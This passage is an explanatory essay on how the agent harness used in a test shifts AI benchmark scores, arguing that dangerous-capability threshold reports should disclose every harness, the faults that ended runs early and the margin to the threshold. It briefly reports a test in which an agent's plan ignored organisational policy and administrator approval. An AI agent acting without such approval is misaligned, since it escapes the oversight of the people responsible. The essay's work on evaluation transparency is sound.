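The Hugging Face example shows how a low score can mislead. The open model gpt-oss-120b attempted eight tasks three times each and failed 13 of the 24 runs. In 11 of those failures, it left no result file. It produced a file in the other 13 runs, and 11 of those files were correct, so its pass rate was 46% overall and 85% when it delivered a result.

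The second figure may not be the better measure of ability, because producing a file is part of the task and the missing runs may have been harder for the model. The two figures do suggest different remedies. The model would have needed better scientific skills if most of the wrong answers had come from bad fitting, but if it often does the fitting and fails to save the result, a reminder or automatic check in the harness might help a lot.

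The guide also cites an audit of Terminal-Bench 2.1 in which moving an OpenAI model from Codex to Terminus-2 lowered its accuracy by up to 29.9 points. The gap shrank when the agents had more time, and the audit attributes the gap more to the time limit than to a difference in ability. A report that gave only the Terminus-2 score would have made the model look much less capable.

This matters most when developers use tests to decide whether a model is dangerous. Many safety frameworks have thresholds beyond which a model needs stronger protections. Suppose a developer set a threshold at 80% on the repaired CORE-Bench. GPT-5.4 scored 51.3% in CORE-Agent and 94.9% in Codex, so the choice of harness would determine whether it crossed the threshold. Someone trying to misuse the model could choose the better harness.

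Anthropic's November 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 contains a real example of the same uncertainty. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Zvi Mowshowitz quotes its account of an exercise in which teams of experts used the model on difficult biological problems. No team's report scored higher than 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and Anthropic concluded that the model had not crossed the company's second threshold for biological risk. But the teams also had significant operational problems, which Anthropic attributed to "specific product surfaces and tool use" and not necessarily to the model's ability.

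Better tools might therefore have produced better reports, but they probably wouldn't have solved everything, because the card also describes errors of judgement, such as citing only superficially relevant literature and overestimating how new an idea was. Mowshowitz agrees with the decision about the threshold, but wants Anthropic to explain what result would have led to a different one. That explanation would help readers judge whether the operational problems could have changed the outcome.

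An interrupted test can also hide unsafe behaviour. In one of Google's tests, the agent was using real tools when a permission error stopped it partway through a task. Only when the testers asked it just to describe its plan did they find that it had not considered the organisation's policies or the need for an administrator's approval.

For a model comparison, it is reasonable to use one fixed harness. A threshold test needs to look for the model's best performance, and Epoch AI similarly recommends leading products such as Claude Code for assessing what frontier models can do. If a developer concludes that a model is below a threshold, its report should include:

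- the exact model version and every harness tried, with the best result as well as the average
- the faults that ended runs early, and whether the developer fixed them and ran the tasks again
- the threshold, set before the test, and how far below it the best result was

A report should state how far the best result is from the threshold, because someone may build a better harness after the test. If the best result is 5 points below the threshold and changing harnesses has moved similar scores by 15, the developer has little reason to be confident that the model will stay below it. The report should also state exactly which version of the model was tested, since versions can differ in ability. Mowshowitz points out that METR had tested an early version of the model underlying Mythos 5.2, and that this version was stronger at AI research than the released one.

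### Objections to disclosure

Describing a configuration takes little extra work, since an evaluator already needs the harness version, settings and limits to run the test. Running more configurations costs money. Zhang and colleagues spent $216 on the 1,800 final runs in their grid of three models and three harnesses, or about 12 cents per run. Kapoor and colleagues spent around $40,000 on 21,730 runs, or about $1.84 per run. Chen and colleagues report that evaluating several agents on ExploitBench, a cybersecurity benchmark, cost tens of thousands of dollars.

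Demanding a full grid would be unreasonable at ExploitBench's prices. A small research group could run the main comparison in one harness and repeat a random sample of the tasks in a second. Even without a second harness, it can publish its settings and run records so someone with more money can extend the work.

Trade secrets are a better reason to withhold some details. A company may have spent months refining a system prompt and not want competitors to copy it. But the company can name the harness and its version, list the tools, and state the limits, the judge and the number of runs without publishing the prompt. An independent evaluator could inspect the rest in confidence. Benchmark authors also have good reasons for keeping hidden tests private, which is why the Hugging Face guide covers what to publish and what to protect for each part of an evaluation.

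If a company won't let outsiders inspect or rerun its harness, its score can still serve as a claim about its product. But the score is weak evidence that the underlying model is better than a rival's, because outsiders can't check how much the harness contributed.

People who buy the whole product still need to know which harness the evaluator tested, because the harness may change with the next update and many buyers can choose another one for the same model. In Runta's comparison, the most expensive harness cost between 1.8 and 5.0 times as much per task as the cheapest, depending on the model. Some object that these buyers don't need to separate the model from the harness, but Zhang and colleagues reply that comparing models is a different task.

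Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's head of policy, argues in Cadena 3's *Evaluadores de IA embebidos* (2026) that a weaker model with a better harness could easily outperform a frontier model. Whether it does depends on how far apart the models are, but a buyer couldn't tell from a table of model names.
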